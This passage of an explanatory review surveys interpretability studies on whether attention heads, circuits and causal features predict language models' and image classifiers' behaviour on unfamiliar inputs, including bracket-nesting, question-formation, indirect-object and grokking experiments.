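|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a model's training settings are familiar, they predict its behaviour better than its internals do. The one-layer models make this column easier for all three predictors, since none of these models follows Nested or has a hierarchical head. When the settings are unfamiliar, they are almost useless for prediction, but the internals still help. The general statistics, which make no reference to nesting, predict just as well as the hierarchical heads, though the heads make the prediction easier to understand.

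### Flattening the attention

Li and colleagues next tested whether the models need these attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the new strings often changed greatly. Across models, the correlation between the two changes was just 0.24.

One likely reason why ordinary accuracy survives is that even attention still allows a model to count. If an opening mark contributes +1 and a closing mark −1, the average over the whole string is

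$$\frac{o(n) - c(n)}{n},$$

which is zero exactly when the totals match. This is enough to classify every ordinary string, but not the new ones.

The direction of the change on new strings depended on the type of head. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at following Nested, as expected if those heads help apply the rule. Models with sign-matching heads became better at following it, even though these heads are also more common in models that follow Nested. Li and colleagues found the same result when they flattened one head at a time and when they replaced each attention pattern with its average. They conjecture that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

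For this comparison, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the heads were sorted by their behaviour on ordinary strings instead, flattening tended to lower the score on new strings for both types. So some heads that predict the rule do work against it, but they can be identified only from their behaviour on the new strings.

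The result also weakens the common inference that a component is unimportant if ablating it has no effect on ordinary inputs. The component may still matter a great deal on other inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backups that can compensate for its removal on ordinary inputs but become unreliable on others.

### Turning statements into questions

The second population was 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each, which differed essentially only in their seeds. They learned to turn a statement such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the question "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, the first auxiliary verb was always the auxiliary of the main clause, so a model could learn to move either one. The two auxiliaries differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing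 dance?" and the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Such heads appeared in 59 of the 79 models. Among those models, 76% mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences. These made up 85% of all the models that did so. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models used the main-clause rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. The heads help predict which models use the rule, but less than one might conclude from the 85% alone.

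Ablating the heads changed the score on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on ordinary sentences perfect. The heads predicted the rule but neither supported nor suppressed it here. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the parenthesis models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

The name "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" also assumes more than the ordinary sentences can establish, because the main auxiliary is always the first one in those sentences. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an imagined translation model. If all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only inputs that separate the two can show which one the neuron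 represents, and whether the model is biased depends on which it is.

### Whether a good predictor has to be a cause

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen inputs is worthwhile even when the prediction doesn't rest on a causal mechanism. They compare their method to correlational studies in genetics, which can link a trait like red hair to a person's response to painkillers. Interventions aren't always more reliable than correlational studies. Editing a gene can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so the surviving cells tend to be those with a defective version of it, which distorts the experiment. An ablation in a neural network could have similar side effects.

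Li and colleagues hold a form of instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory should be judged by its predictions and not by whether the things it describes are real. They also have the practical aim of specifying the conditions under which a model may fail, as engineers do for instruments.

A correlation found in one set of models may not hold for models unlike them, which may partly explain the fall from 0.85 to 0.73. The method also needed a population of models and two rules that the researchers already knew. A one-layer model's lack of a hierarchical head correctly predicts that it won't follow Nested, but doesn't show whether it will count or look at the first symbol.

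Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, make the case for causal features. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model, and tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Take inputs that the model gets right and use distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry an intermediate result. In indirect object identification, this could be whether the right name came first or second.
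2. Run the model on a new input and copy its activation along those directions into runs on $k$ of the inputs from step 1.
3. Count how often the patched runs give the answer $\hat y_i$ that the proposed algorithm requires:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[y_i^{\text{patched}} = \hat y_i\big].$$

A low score suggests that the model failed to compute the intermediate result on the new input, so its answer is probably wrong.

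Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and with an ordinary probe trained to recognise wrong answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows two of their five tasks. The price task is to determine whether an item's price falls within a given range. The scores are again AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
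|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, ordinary | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

The probe did best on ordinary price questions but lost most of its predictive value when the currency symbol changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such shifts. Its advantage was smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. It scored 0.810 on multiple-choice exam questions with distracting text, compared with 0.770 for confidence.

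These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who predicted which rule each of many models would follow, not which inputs a single model would get wrong. Li and colleagues show that a feature can usefully predict a behaviour without supporting it. Huang and colleagues show that when the inputs change, features with a causal role usually predict errors better than features without one. However, some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

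Circuits can also help predict which ordinary inputs a model will get wrong. Senthil Kumar found this with condensed circuits, mostly in larger models. The margin between the right and wrong answers in a condensed circuit predicted the original model's mistakes with a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary circuit of the same size. The full model's own margin would score 1, because it determines which answers count as errors. The AUROC is therefore a good test of how well a circuit represents the model, but the circuit gives no warning of errors that we couldn't get more easily from the model itself.

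### A failure that the circuit explains

In one small transformer, the circuit explains a complete failure on new inputs. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer models on invented facts and on combinations of them. An everyday equivalent is completing "Barack's wife was born in" by combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle was born in 1964". Training included every individual fact, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination.

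The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on unseen combinations of the 95% of facts that were not held out was below 10%, but it approached 100% after about 50 times as much training. Its accuracy on combinations of the 5% of facts that were held out was still zero after two million steps.

A form of activation patching showed that the lower layers look up the first fact and store the linking entity (Michelle, in the example). The upper layers then look up the second fact. Since each layer has its own weights, the model needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it in the second step. Storing that copy doesn't reduce training loss if the fact never appears second in a combination. The model can therefore recall a held-out fact when asked for it directly but can't retrieve it in the second step of a combination.

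Wang, Yue and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the failure, so it wasn't a prediction. But it can be tested. For example, if it is right, the model should be able to use a held-out fact in the first step when it has already seen the second fact used in the second step. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) supports the general account. It reports that the circuit doesn't automatically apply to every memorised fact, and that including combinations of the held-out facts in the training data brings those facts into the same circuit in fewer training steps.

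### Simplifications that match only on familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a model's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such simplifications remain accurate on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The first layer appears to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to find the last bracket still open.

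Reducing the second layer's queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four produced a simplified model that made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A version with eight dimensions failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which the original often handled correctly. Anyone who judged the original by a simplified version would have expected it to generalise worse than it did.

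The likely reason is that the largest directions carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. This is usually enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. The model needs finer distinctions for other strings, but these account for little of the variation, so the simplification discards them.

Friedman and colleagues found the opposite effect when they replaced the second layer's attention with a version that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it scored slightly above the original's 75% or so. The original makes some of its mistakes because it also gives weight to other positions, even when the right one scores highest. An interpretation based only on the top position therefore misses the cause of these mistakes.

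They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. When they simplified one head, apparently an induction head, the model's predictions for repeated names matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in the other languages.

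### Repeating both names

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has a clearly stated algorithm, which is to output the name that isn't repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where that algorithm should fail. The first version adds "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names appear twice. The second also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so the right name appears more often than the wrong one.

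The table shows the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as a share of the model | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 |

The stated algorithm predicts that the model will fail on the new prompts, while the circuit, run on its own, predicts almost no loss. The model's behaviour falls between the two predictions. A logit difference of 2.12 still gives "Mary" a probability of 0.89 if we consider only the two names.

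The circuit does too well because the test removes the information that makes the new prompts difficult. In the original prompts, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit's connections to the heads that detect repetition start only from the second "John". The test ablates all other connections, so those heads cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated in the new prompts. Nainani and colleagues restored the missing connections from the repeated "Mary", 10 for the first version and 20 for the second. This brought the circuit's logit difference to 77% and 79% of the model's, respectively.

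A new search for circuits, run from scratch on the new prompts, found that the model uses all 26 of the original heads. The list of heads therefore generalised well, but the stated algorithm and the list of connections did not. The analysis also found that an early head favours whichever name came first, and that the model does better when that is the right name.

### Circuits that transfer in only one direction

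Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer more widely. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They then found a circuit for each variant and measured how faithful it was on the others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

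Out of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. Most of these results come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-2 small accounts for ten pairs. Its circuits transferred both ways in the three pairs that involved completing a repeated sequence. Of the seven pairs that involved indirect objects, six had circuits that transferred one way and one had circuits that transferred in neither direction.

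Some failures to transfer were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the larger models, the circuit for recalling the first of eight listed objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

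Rai, Geva and Yao interpret the failures as evidence that models use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. This is plausible for the seven pairs that failed in both directions. It is less certain for the rest, because the indirect-object results show that a circuit can become unfaithful when it lacks a few connections, even though the model still uses the same heads. Their test also counts a circuit as failing only when it performs worse than the model. A circuit that outperforms the model, as the original indirect-object circuit does when both names are repeated, would pass despite misrepresenting the model.

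High faithfulness on a varied test set doesn't guarantee that a circuit will work on new inputs, because the circuit may contain several mechanisms, each of which may fail on different inputs. A single circuit found using a mixture of addition and object-recall questions in Llama-3.1-8B had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall. It consisted almost entirely of connections from the circuits found separately for each task, which were nearly useless on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12.

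### Ranking models by how stable their circuits are

If a model's circuits change with the type of input, the model may also be less accurate on types it hasn't seen. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, turned this idea into a Circuit Alignment Score for image classifiers. They extract a circuit for each class of object in each visual style, such as photographs or cartoons. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, the score is

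$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}.$$

A model scores highly if its circuit for dogs is similar in photographs and cartoons but different from its circuit for horses. If the average similarity is 0.8 within classes and 0.3 between them, the score is 0.5.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 classifiers that varied in architecture, training objective and regularisation. Only one of the four architectures was a transformer. For each classifier, they computed the score from three visual styles and measured accuracy on a fourth. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.88. It was 0.73 for validation accuracy on the familiar styles and between 0.14 and 0.58 for three measures of activation similarity. Among models with the same architecture, the score's correlation was at least 0.91, so the result doesn't come only from differences between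 architectures.

The method needs labelled images in several styles because it makes comparisons across styles. With only one style, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that ranking models by this score becomes reliable as the number of styles $M$ grows, with the chance of putting two models in the wrong order falling at least as fast as $1/M$. The order in this proof is that of the models' true scores, not their accuracies. To connect the two, they assume that a model with higher accuracy on new styles always has a higher true score. They prove something close to this only for models with perfect accuracy, which must have stable and distinct circuits. For all other models, their evidence for the assumption is the measured correlations. If the assumption held exactly, the rank correlation would approach 1 with enough styles. A correlation of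 0.88 from three styles is equally compatible with the assumption being exactly true or only roughly true.
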